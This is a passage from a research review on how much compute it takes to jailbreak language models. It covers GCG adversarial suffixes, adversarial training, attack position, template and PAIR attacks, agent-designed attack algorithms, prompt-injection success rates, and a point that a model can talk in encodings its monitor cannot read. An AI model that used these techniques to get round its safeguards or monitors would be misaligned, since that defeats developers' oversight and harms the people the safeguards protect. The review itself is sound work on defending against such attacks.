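Against a model that trained only on 5-token suffixes, an attacker gains more per unit of compute by lengthening the suffix than by running more iterations. Going from 5 to 120 tokens multiplies the compute per iteration by 2.4 and the odds of success by 17. Getting the same improvement from extra iterations alone would take 17 times as much compute if the log-odds line has slope 1, and more if the slope is lower.

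Neither comparison measures how much compute it takes to break the well-trained models. Fu and colleagues ran 500 iterations at every suffix length and recorded how often the attack succeeded, not how many FLOPs each success took. GCG changes at most one token per iteration, so 500 iterations allow an average of 25 changes per position in a 20-token suffix but only about four in a 120-token suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible suffixes also grows from about 10^90 to 10^540. More of them may work, but the search covers a smaller fraction of the possible suffixes.

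The long attacks may therefore have been far from full strength, which could explain why they did no better than short ones against the model trained on 20 tokens. A longer search might restore the advantage of length, or it might confirm that the model has learned to ignore suffixes in general. To find out, researchers would need to run each attack until it reached a fixed success rate and plot the FLOPs used against suffix length. Howe and colleagues measured attack FLOPs this way for ten-token suffixes at different amounts of training.

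### How long does an attack need to be?

A longer suffix helps an attacker only until the suffix has enough influence over the output. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this influence by replacing the first tokens of a random 40-token text so that a model continued it with an exact sequence of random tokens. For Pythia-70M, a 50% success rate required replacing about 12 tokens for one output token, 17 for two and 33 for four. For targets longer than one token, that is roughly eight replaced tokens per output token.

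This search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn, so a 12-token attack took about 600,000 runs of the model, the same number as 4,700 GCG iterations with 128 candidates each. The number of runs grows in proportion to attack length, and each run takes more compute on longer texts.

These figures help explain why ten tokens are enough to attack a classifier. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits of information, while choosing between two labels takes one. If it takes eight input tokens to control one output token, flipping a label would take about half an input token. This is a crude estimate, since a trained classifier isn't a model continuing random text, but it suggests that a ten-token suffix is more than long enough. A jailbreak that has to force several words of a reply needs more tokens, although a phrase like "Sure, here is" should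 be easier to produce than random tokens.

Fort also attacked the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacker had to control 15 to 25 bits of input to control one bit of output, and this ratio showed no steady trend with model size. None of the models had adversarial training, which Fort expects would change the ratio. Measuring the ratio before and after adversarial training would show whether the defense makes every attacking token less effective or only blocks the kinds of suffix that GCG finds.

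A more pessimistic result comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part with a small weight α. Each bad sentence in the prompt makes it more likely, from the model's point of view, that the text comes from the bad part. The model then continues in the same style. They prove that a prompt of

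(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behavior within ε of the bad part's level. Here ε is a margin of error, not the shift in the linear model, and β measures how much evidence each sentence provides.

The prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If safety training makes the bad part a million times rarer, the attacker needs 2.8 more sentences when β = 5 and 0.7 more when β = 20. Both β values are within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Llama models. They tested the idea by fine-tuning a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to behave badly and using its sentences to prompt the original model. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences. Adding a safety instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence.

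This doesn't contradict the square-root rule. Fu and colleagues bound the damage from a limited number of tokens with limited influence, while Wolf and colleagues ask whether some prompt works when it can be as long as necessary. Their proof also assumes the bad part stays distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt gets. Adversarial training could undermine that assumption by teaching the model to treat a run of harmful sentences as a reason to refuse. The Llama model in the test had ordinary safety training, without adversarial suffixes.

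If the attack did work on adversarially trained models, each prompt would take a tiny fraction of the compute of a GCG attack with hundreds of iterations. The attacker has to fine-tune the bad copy once, but after that each prompt is just a few sentences of generated text, with no search.

Much longer prompts are already a practical threat. Howe and colleagues point to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behavior and succeeds more often as the prompt grows. They note that the number of examples could explain this, or that models with long context windows could be easier to attack in general. In either case, training on 20-token suffixes gives little reason to expect protection, because the added text is far longer than 120 tokens and is made up of ordinary sentences rather than optimized gibberish.

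## Does the extra cost survive a change of attack method or position?

The defender trained against GCG with the adversarial tokens at the end of the prompt, but an attacker can use a different method or position. Howe and colleagues tested both changes on their saved, adversarially trained models. The protection carries over well to a weaker attack at the end of the prompt, but much less reliably to other positions.

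### A different method in the same place

Like GCG, BEAST adds its tokens at the end of the prompt. Howe and colleagues ran it against GCG-trained Pythia models on Spam and Qwen2.5 models on Harmless. Training against GCG made models of every size harder to break with BEAST, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. It was proportional to the improvement against GCG itself, so the change of attack gave larger models no advantage or disadvantage. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers used weaker settings for BEAST than its inventors had used for jailbreaks.

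Training on a weak attack and testing on a strong one works much less well. When small Pythia models trained against RandomToken, GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. If the log-odds line has slope 1, the attacker then needs at least six times as much compute for GCG, but the attack still works on most inputs. Larger models benefited less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models spot attacks with simple heuristics, so they learn something useful just from seeing strange text after an email, while larger models may need more sophisticated examples. Nobody has tested this guess. The training schedule may also contribute, since small models trained for many more rounds.

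Training can also change which attack is weaker. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on perturbed internal activations instead of attacked text. For Qwen2.5-3B on IMDB, this reduced GCG's success rate from 99% to 26%, but RandomToken's only from 98% to 38%. RandomToken made up to 500 random tries per review and GCG ran for up to ten iterations, with the random tries taking less than half as much compute. He, Lin and colleagues suggest that random suffixes exploit a bias toward labelling negative reviews as positive that GCG didn't fully expose.

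*CHASE* (2026) compares chat models that had the same starting model and training procedure but different attacks in their training data. One was trained on prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request. It resisted PAIR well but did much worse against attacks that work differently. Attack success fell by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for a model trained on attacks discovered through reinforcement learning.

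### Moving the adversarial tokens

In a second test, Howe and colleagues again used GCG but inserted its ten tokens 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies between examples. On Spam, this part is the email, so the last tenth of the email comes after the adversarial tokens. Large Pythia models kept most of the robustness they had gained from training on suffixes. Small ones improved more slowly as training continued, and some stopped improving.

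The model size needed for robustness to transfer to the new position depends on the task. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's robustness transferred on Spam, as it did for Pythia models of that size, but not on the harder Harmless task.

No model size showed reliable protection when the attack tokens moved to the front of the prompt. This result comes from a single random seed, because attacks at the front take much longer to run. When only the end of a text changes, software can reuse the model's stored calculations for everything before it, but a change at the front means recalculating the whole text for each candidate. For a 500-token email followed by a two-token answer prompt, each candidate requires processing about 12 tokens when the attack is at the end, 62 at the 90% position and 512 at the front. An attack at the front therefore takes about 40 times as much compute per candidate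 as one at the end, which partly makes up for the missing protection. The standard FLOP formula misses this difference because it counts the whole text in all three cases.

He et al. suggest that position matters so much for these classifiers because the model computes its label from the internal state at the last token, so tokens near the end influence the label more directly. The table gives GCG's success rates against Pythia-1.4B on IMDB before and after a version of their training that covers only positions near the end. The last column converts the change in odds into compute, assuming a log-odds slope of 1.

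| Position of the tokens | Before training | After training | Rise in attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 97% | 26% | 92-fold |
| Inside the text | 58% | 34% | 2.7-fold |
| Front | 26% | 24% | 1.1-fold |

Before adversarial training, an attacker would choose the end of the text. Afterward, the best position may be inside the text, although with only 100 test reviews the difference between success rates of 34% and 26% could be chance. An attacker who always uses the best single position needs 63 times as much compute after training as before, so most of the protection remains. Attacks at the front look weak partly because each search ran for only ten iterations. If the log-odds of success keep rising linearly with the log of iterations, 128 iterations would raise the success rate at the front from 24% to 53% at a slope of 0.5, or to 80% at a slope of 1.

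Attacks on chat models do not consistently work better at the end of the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG at the front and at the end of 100 harmful requests on five open models. The front worked better on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%) and the end on Mistral-7B (94% against 71%). Trying the optimized tokens in both positions sometimes raised the success rate. On Vicuna-7B, tokens optimized for the front succeeded on 83% of requests there, and on 99% when the attacker could also try them at the end. The second try takes one more run of the model, while the same gain from a longer search would take about 20 times as much compute at slope 1.

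*SlotGCG* (2026) reports a finer test that tried every possible insertion point in 50 prompts. The end never gave the lowest loss, but this could happen by chance because the end is only one of many candidates. If each prompt had 20 insertion points and position made no difference, the end would have about an 8% chance of never coming first. Both studies show that attackers have good alternatives to suffixes, but neither used adversarially trained models, so they don't show how much protection a defender would lose.

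The application determines whether an attacker can use these alternatives. In PasswordMatch, the user types only after the system password, so an attack near the end is realistic, but a spammer writes the whole email and can put the tokens anywhere. The main attack–defense plot uses the Spam task with suffixes only, so it probably overstates how much protection a spam filter would get.

### The slope under an unfamiliar attack

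Howe and colleagues redrew their attack–defense curves for two unfamiliar attacks, GCG at the 90% position and BEAST. They kept the same suffix training on the horizontal axis and plotted the compute needed for the unfamiliar attack on the vertical axis. They report that the slope is even worse for the defender than with the familiar attack.

Protection can transfer well to BEAST even if the slope is lower. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for GCG and 0.25 for BEAST. Each time training multiplies the compute GCG needs by ten, it multiplies the compute BEAST needs by about three. The model keeps getting safer against both attacks, but more slowly against BEAST. For the small models that stopped improving at the 90% position, the slope is close to zero, and further training on suffixes adds almost no protection there.

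Models of all sizes improve at similar rates when training and test use the same attack, but at the 90% position larger models improve faster, so the gap widens as training continues. This is some of the better evidence that size itself helps the defender, though the larger models also reached strong training attacks in fewer rounds.

### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

An attacker can choose among all known attacks and may invent new ones, so breaking a model takes only as much compute as the most efficient attack that works. If GCG needs 10^16 FLOPs to reach a given success rate, the most efficient attack needs at most that many, but testing with GCG alone can't show how many fewer.

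The attack that needs the least compute can also change during training. In this made-up example, a second attack initially needs four times as much compute as GCG, but its compute requirement rises with a slope of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for GCG. All compute figures are relative to GCG's initial requirement.

| Defense compute | Cost of GCG | Cost of the second attack | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
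| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 256 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 65,536 | 256 | 64 | 64 |

A test with GCG correctly measures the compute an attacker needs up to a 256-fold increase in defense compute. Beyond that, it increasingly overstates the compute needed, and the relevant slope drops to 0.25. A third attack that training doesn't affect at all would permanently cap the compute an attacker needs.

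Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a simple template attack on one 7-billion-parameter chat model reached 50% success with about a seventeenth of the compute that GCG needed.

### Attackers who study the defense

Attackers can also design an attack around a particular defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

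Three of the 12 defenses trained a model on examples of attacks. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but an adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time. Adapted attacks succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson as earlier research on image models, where training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Howe and colleagues' procedure does search during training, and its limits are consistent with this lesson, since training on suffix attacks protects well against suffixes but poorly against attack tokens placed at the front.

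The 90% figures don't measure what the attacks cost. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of compute to test whether each defense could be broken at all. They argue that a defense isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. The adversarially trained classifiers fall far short of that standard, since even a very long GCG search costs only a few dollars per input.

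Some of the most effective attacks use very little compute. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The humans relied mainly on time and ingenuity, which a plot of attack compute doesn't show.

### Better search algorithms

A better search algorithm reduces the compute an attacker needs, even if the attacker still uses only suffixes. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Breadth Beats Depth* higher success rates and shorter running times for several GCG-type methods after changing how the search explores possible suffixes.

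AI agents can now make such improvements themselves. In *Claudini*, coding agents started with more than 30 published attack algorithms and wrote new versions. They tested these under a fixed compute budget and used the results to write the next ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. With 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per attack, the best published method succeeded against it on 47.5% of 40 test queries, and the best agent-designed method succeeded on 80%.

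The agents also produced an algorithm that broke Meta-SecAlign-70B, an adversarially trained model, in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The agents had developed their algorithm on three unrelated models with random target text, so the gain didn't depend on studying this defense. Each attack could use up to 10^18 FLOPs, which would cost about 30 cents at the chip prices used earlier.

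The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and *Claudini* treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Development also took little compute. Against the safeguard model, each run tested 100 versions of the algorithm on one query, using 10^15 FLOPs per version. The total is a third of the budget for a single final attack, not counting the compute for the agents themselves. As with adversarial training, this compute is spent once, and everyone with access to the algorithm benefits.

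The rise from 47.5% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 4.4. If the log-odds slope is 1, the new algorithm needs 4.4 times less compute to reach the same success rate. A defender who keeps training with the old algorithm would then need about 20 times more compute to bring the attacker's required compute back to its previous level if the attack–defense slope is 0.5, and about 380 times more if it is 0.25.

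A defender can use the better algorithm too. Because the search accounts for most of the defense compute, a more efficient search reduces that compute by almost the same factor. The effect is much like giving both sides 4.4 times more compute. At an attack–defense slope of 0.5, the compute an attacker needs falls by about half, instead of by three-quarters when only the attacker has the better algorithm. Using it for defense doesn't protect open models that attackers have already copied.

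### Can measured cost still rank defenses?

An upper bound can help a developer choose between defenses, even though it is a poor guarantee. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers choose attacks that repay their cost, so a high cost can deter them as effectively as a low success rate. If two models face the same attacks, with the same access and allowed positions, the one that takes more compute to break is the better choice under those conditions. The BEAST results support this for closely related attacks, because models that were harder to break with GCG were also harder to break with BEAST.

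A ranking based on one attack can still be badly wrong. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used five attacks to test chat models that had undergone several kinds of adversarial training. The figures are success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests at fixed attack settings, not compute costs. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded.

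| Training method | GCG | Any of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, perturbs the input's numerical representation | 4% | 88% |
| LAT, perturbs internal activations | 9% | 94% |
| MixAT-GCG, combines CAT with GCG | 4% | 77% |
| DAT, applies CAT to a wider range of natural prompts | 8% | 36% |

DAT is clearly the best defense when all five attacks are counted. It looks slightly worse than CAT and MixAT-GCG against GCG alone, but that difference is four requests and could be chance. Almost all of DAT's advantage comes from one attack that uses fluent prompts written by another model, which broke the other three defenses between 77% and 94% of the time. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 18% of requests with DAT, compared with 75% for MixAT-GCG and 93% for CAT.

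It is therefore much safer to test each defense with several very different attacks and rank it by the one that needs the least compute than to rank defenses by GCG alone. The ranking still holds only for the positions and access the test allowed, and a new attack can overturn it.

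## Do larger chat models cost more to break?

Most of the evidence comes from chat models with ordinary safety training. Their developers used examples and ratings of good answers to teach them to refuse harmful requests, but did not search for adversarial suffixes during training. Fu and colleagues did train chat models against such suffixes, but their models all had 7 to 13 billion parameters, a range too narrow to show much about the effect of size.

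Howe and colleagues found that each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, resisted GCG better than the next smaller one on StrongREJECT, the only chat task in their study. The Qwen2.5 classifiers did not show this pattern.

The scoring probably understates the trend in the chat models, because it covers only requests that each model refused before the attack. The smallest model refused just over half of all requests, so its score covers only those that even a weak model refuses. The largest refused nearly all of them, so its score also includes borderline requests, on which attacks should succeed more easily.

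Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training. In their classifier experiments, larger models learned more from each adversarial example, and they suggest that the same holds when chat models are trained to refuse. This explanation fits the weak effect of size on Qwen2.5 classifiers, which had no safety training. But it extends a result about GCG suffixes to a different kind of training, and it assumes that the Qwen team gave every size comparable safety training. Researchers could test the explanation by giving models of several sizes identical refusal training and attacking them before and after.

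The StrongREJECT results also don't show how much compute an attack takes. The list of attack settings has no iteration count for this task, so the success rates can't be converted into FLOPs.

### Compute to reach 50% success

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured attack compute on ten open models, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and repeating each test with ten random seeds. An attack gets at most ten steps per request and stops at the first success. At each step, the target model replies and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classifies the reply as harmful or not.

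They plot the results as a risk–compute curve. For each limit on the number of steps, the vertical axis shows the share of requests broken within that limit, and the horizontal axis shows the average compute used per request, including requests that break immediately and those that never break. Their main summary measure is the average compute, in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), at which the curve first reaches 50%. If the curve stays below 50% for all ten steps, the model has no finite value.

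The three attacks work very differently:

- GCG optimizes a 20-token suffix.
- PAIR has another chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrite the request after each refusal.
- JailBroken puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates, chosen at random. One asks the model to play an amoral character. Another encodes the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

The figures for the three Qwen2.5 chat models come from attacks that ran GCG for ten steps. This is a very short search, since GCG ran for up to 128 iterations in the classifier experiments and 500 in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

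| | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, TFLOPs to 50% success | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR, TFLOPs to 50% success | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Templates, TFLOPs to 50% success | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| GCG, success within ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR, success within ten steps | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Templates, success within ten steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |

PAIR's success rates are probably too high. In one published example, the original request was for a way to download pirated files without getting caught. After nine rewrites, the prompt was a request for how to share open-source software. The model gave instructions, and the judge labelled the reply unsafe. The judge receives only the rewritten prompt and the reply, so it can't detect when an attack has drifted from its goal.

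Results are similar on JailbreakBench, a second benchmark of 100 requests, where GCG's compute rises from 24.3 to 482.0 TFLOPs and the template attack's from 8.5 to 23.2. Some requests appear in both benchmarks, so the second is only a partial check of the first result.

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects a model well against GCG but does little against templates. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute used by the attack rises 20-fold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for templates.

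### How much of the compute goes to the judge?

The 7-billion-parameter model is about 15 times larger than the smallest one, so each run takes about 15 times as much compute. GCG's 20-fold rise in compute therefore implies only about 1.3 times as many steps. On these figures, attacking the larger model takes more compute mainly because each run takes more.

That division is misleading because the totals include the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and uses roughly the same compute whatever the target. Against the smallest model, the judge uses far more compute than the template attack itself.

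The paper doesn't list the compute for a judge call separately, and its stated text lengths don't fit its results. At the stated length of about 2,000 tokens, one judge call would take 32 TFLOPs, but the whole template attack on the smallest model takes 8.2 TFLOPs. Similarly, at the stated length of about 100 tokens, one GCG step against an 8-billion-parameter model should take more than 200 TFLOPs, but GCG reached 50% success against a model of that size with 59.3 TFLOPs.

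Both figures make sense if the true lengths are about a quarter of the stated ones. One template attempt on the smallest model then takes 8.1 TFLOPs, and one GCG step on the 8-billion-parameter model takes 61 TFLOPs. English text averages about four characters per token, so the stated lengths may be in characters rather than tokens. The next table uses the shorter lengths to estimate the average number of steps each attack had taken when it reached 50% success.

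| | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge call, TFLOPs | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One GCG step with judge, TFLOPs | 11 | 29 | 59 |
| GCG steps per request | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| One template attempt with judge, TFLOPs | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Template attempts per request | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

On these estimates, GCG needs almost four times as many steps against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the smallest, and the template attack needs 2.5 times as many attempts. Larger models are harder to break with either attack, and they also take more compute to run. Nearly all of the increase in GCG steps comes between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, although the ten-step limit makes differences among the more robust models look smaller than they are.

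An attacker who reads the replies doesn't need to run a judge. Without the judge, compute rises nearly 60-fold for GCG and nearly 40-fold for templates from the smallest model to the largest. Most of the gap between 20-fold and 2.8-fold therefore comes from the judge rather than from a difference in how model size affects the two attacks.

Templates are still by far the better choice for the attacker. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, they take about 2.4 TFLOPs, not counting the judge, compared with 345 for GCG, and they succeed on more requests. At the chip prices used earlier, 2.4 TFLOPs cost less than a millionth of a dollar, so a 40-fold rise from a near-zero cost doesn't deter attackers.

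The judge also affects the comparison with pretraining compute. By the token estimates that Howe and colleagues use, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model took about nine times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. Between those two models, the published compute for GCG roughly doubles as a share of pretraining compute, while the share for templates falls to a third. When the judge's compute is excluded, both shares rise with size, by a factor of about seven for GCG and four for templates. This is consistent with the long-run claim about size, but it rests on three models from one family, none of them adversarially trained.

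### Same size, different training

Four of the ten models are versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. All four have 8 billion parameters, so differences between them come from training. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate good answers, including refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as math problems.

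| Training stage | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR, TFLOPs to 50% | Templates, TFLOPs to 50% | Success within ten steps (GCG / PAIR / templates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| SFT | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 31% / 42% / 50% |
| DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 52% / 75% / 67% |
| RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54% / 79% / 90% |

The model is most robust after SFT, and the later stages undo part of the gain. Template attacks break the final version, which people would normally use, with half the compute they need for the SFT version. Under GCG, there is no clear difference between the last two stages. On HarmBench, the attack needs slightly less compute after RLVR than before it, and on JailbreakBench it needs slightly more.

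A template attempt on a model of this size takes about 9 TFLOPs, including the judge. The attack therefore needs about one attempt per request against the base model, almost six after SFT and about three after RLVR. Across the Qwen2.5 sizes, the number of attempts rises only from 1.0 to 2.5, so one stage of training changed robustness to templates more than a 15-fold increase in size did.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to a fixed set of preferences containing few attacks, and that RLVR's simple right-or-wrong rewards make careful refusal less of a priority. They didn't test either explanation. If the second is correct, a developer could recover some of the lost robustness by mixing harmful requests into the final stage.

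The 50% threshold also hides a difference between the two attacks on the SFT model. Neither GCG nor PAIR reaches 50% success, so the compute required counts as infinite for both. But PAIR succeeds on 42% of requests and gains about seven times as much success per unit of compute as GCG.

### Safety training that helped one attack

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is the closest model in the study to an adversarially trained chat model. Its developers took Qwen3-4B, a more recent Qwen chat model, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language.

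| Attack | Qwen3-4B, TFLOPs to 50% | SafeRL, TFLOPs to 50% | Success within ten steps, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% / 83% |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% / 75% |
| GCG | not reached | 189.0 | 36% / 67% |

After the extra training, breaking the model takes somewhat more compute with templates and PAIR but much less with GCG. The same pattern appears on JailbreakBench, where GCG's success rate rises from 28% to 63%. Against PAIR, the original model is more robust at low attack compute, and SafeRL becomes more robust only as the attack continues.

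Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to a mismatch, since the training used natural language and GCG produces gibberish. That explains why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it. Something else in the reinforcement learning must have weakened the original model's resistance to suffixes. The result is a strong reason not to expect robustness to carry over from one kind of attack to another in chat models, even though it carried over from GCG to BEAST in the classifiers.

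The protection also depends on the subject of the request. With templates, the compute needed for 50% success against SafeRL varies about fivefold across HarmBench's six categories, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attacker gets more success per unit of compute against SafeRL than against the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the likely cause is uneven training data, because safety datasets often cover some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others. An attacker cares about the compute needed for one particular category, so an average over all six can be misleading.

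### Searching on a smaller model

An attacker can avoid the compute needed to search on a large target by searching for a suffix on a smaller open model, called a surrogate, and then trying it on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B as the target, and the transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further search on the surrogate barely helped.

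The paper identifies the surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO in its description of the experiment but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results. A search step on the half-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about a sixteenth of the compute of a step on the target, whereas a step on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model would save no compute. With either surrogate, the attacker doesn't need the target's weights, which is the main advantage when the target is a commercial chatbot.

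The plateau limits how far an attacker can avoid the effect of model size by transferring suffixes. A direct GCG attack on the smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded on 36% of requests in ten steps, more than twice the plateau rate. Transfer may work better between closely related models or with a suffix optimized on many requests at once, as in the original GCG work.

Xiu, Yang and colleagues tested 40 chat models in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* and found that, in other model families too, size only partly predicts how many optimization rounds and suffix tokens an attack needs.

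### Expert hours against deployed systems

The developers of commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude don't publish parameter counts or the compute used per reply, so outside testers can't count FLOPs and measure effort in other ways.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier one and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

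That 40-fold rise is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The companies had added further safety training and separate models that monitor conversations for harmful content, and AISI measured the whole system rather than the chat model alone. The gap also partly reflects what attackers already knew. The experts applied a publicly known jailbreak to the first system, and the 10 minutes don't include the work of inventing it. They had to develop a new one for the second system.

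In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's jailbreaking team, reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Size can't explain this difference, since the model was the same. Recent models from different providers took anywhere from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

AISI also compared models' robustness in a public attack competition with their general capability, measured by scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to targeted investment by the companies. Capability usually rises with size within a model family, but the two aren't the same.

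Capability can even help the attacker. AISI notes that an attacker and a capable model can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The Base64 template probably also depends on capability, since the model must decode the request to answer it.

Results for newer Anthropic models are also mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, and by extension its general-access version, Fable 5, was about as vulnerable to attacks on AI agents as the older Opus 4.8, although Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one outside benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 was the company's most capable general-access model at the time.

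Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and an hour of an expert's work has no fixed equivalent in FLOPs. Experts also get better with practice and develop new tools, so the same number of hours represents a stronger attack each year. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, so seven hours spread over a thousand harmful requests comes to about 25 seconds each, whereas the FLOP figures for GCG include a new search for every request.

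Automation could make expert hours an even less stable unit of attacker effort, because it replaces some of the expert's time with computation. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert testers also continue to find weaknesses. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied.

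All these hours apply to systems that the attacker can reach only through the developer's service. AISI points out that with open weights, an attacker can remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor with little effort. The compute figures for GCG on Qwen2.5 and Tulu 3 therefore matter less in practice, because GCG needs the weights, and someone who has them can usually retrain the model to comply instead of searching for a suffix on each request.

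### Success by number of attempts

Some developers and testers report how the success rate of attacks grows with repeated attempts. Many of these figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, success would reach 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The much lower measured rate at a hundred attempts suggests that some targets are much harder than others. The same variation in difficulty produces smooth average curves for repeated jailbreak attempts.

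On the log-odds scale, the slope is about 1 between one and ten attempts and about 0.5 between ten and a hundred. These slopes are an encouraging sign that results on small models can describe the shape of the curve for a deployed system, even if they can't predict its height.

Results for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, depend heavily on what the model is doing. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against it in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and used extended reasoning, the attack success rate without additional safeguards was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With the safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

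The slope without safeguards is again about 0.5. If the slope is the same with safeguards, an attacker would need about seven times as many attempts to reverse the drop of about 21 percentage points and get back to 78.6%.

The number of attempts still doesn't measure compute, because one attempt might be a single short reply or a long task in which the model reads dozens of pages. It also leaves out the work of designing the attack. To convert attempts into FLOPs, a tester would need the model's size, the number of tokens processed in each attempt and the compute spent writing the attacks. A developer could log all three for its own models, then compare several sizes without revealing their parameter counts by reporting attack compute relative to the smallest model.

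OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques aimed directly at robustness. The odds that a request gets through fell by a factor of about 7.5. To make up the difference, an attacker would need more than 50 times as many attempts if the log-odds slope for repeated attempts is 0.5, or about 7.5 times as many if it is 1. Both figures assume that the attacker keeps using the same kinds of jailbreak, but an adaptive attacker would try others.

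## Can defenders get more robustness from the same compute?

The attack–defense slopes measured on classifiers all come from one defense, training on text attacks found by GCG. That defense needs a lot of compute, nearly all of it for the search. Researchers have since found ways to produce training attacks with much less compute, and developers can also use compute for defense while the model is answering. Most of the evidence is about how much compute these methods save, but the long-run balance between attackers and defenders depends on whether they raise the slope.

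### A constant saving or a better slope

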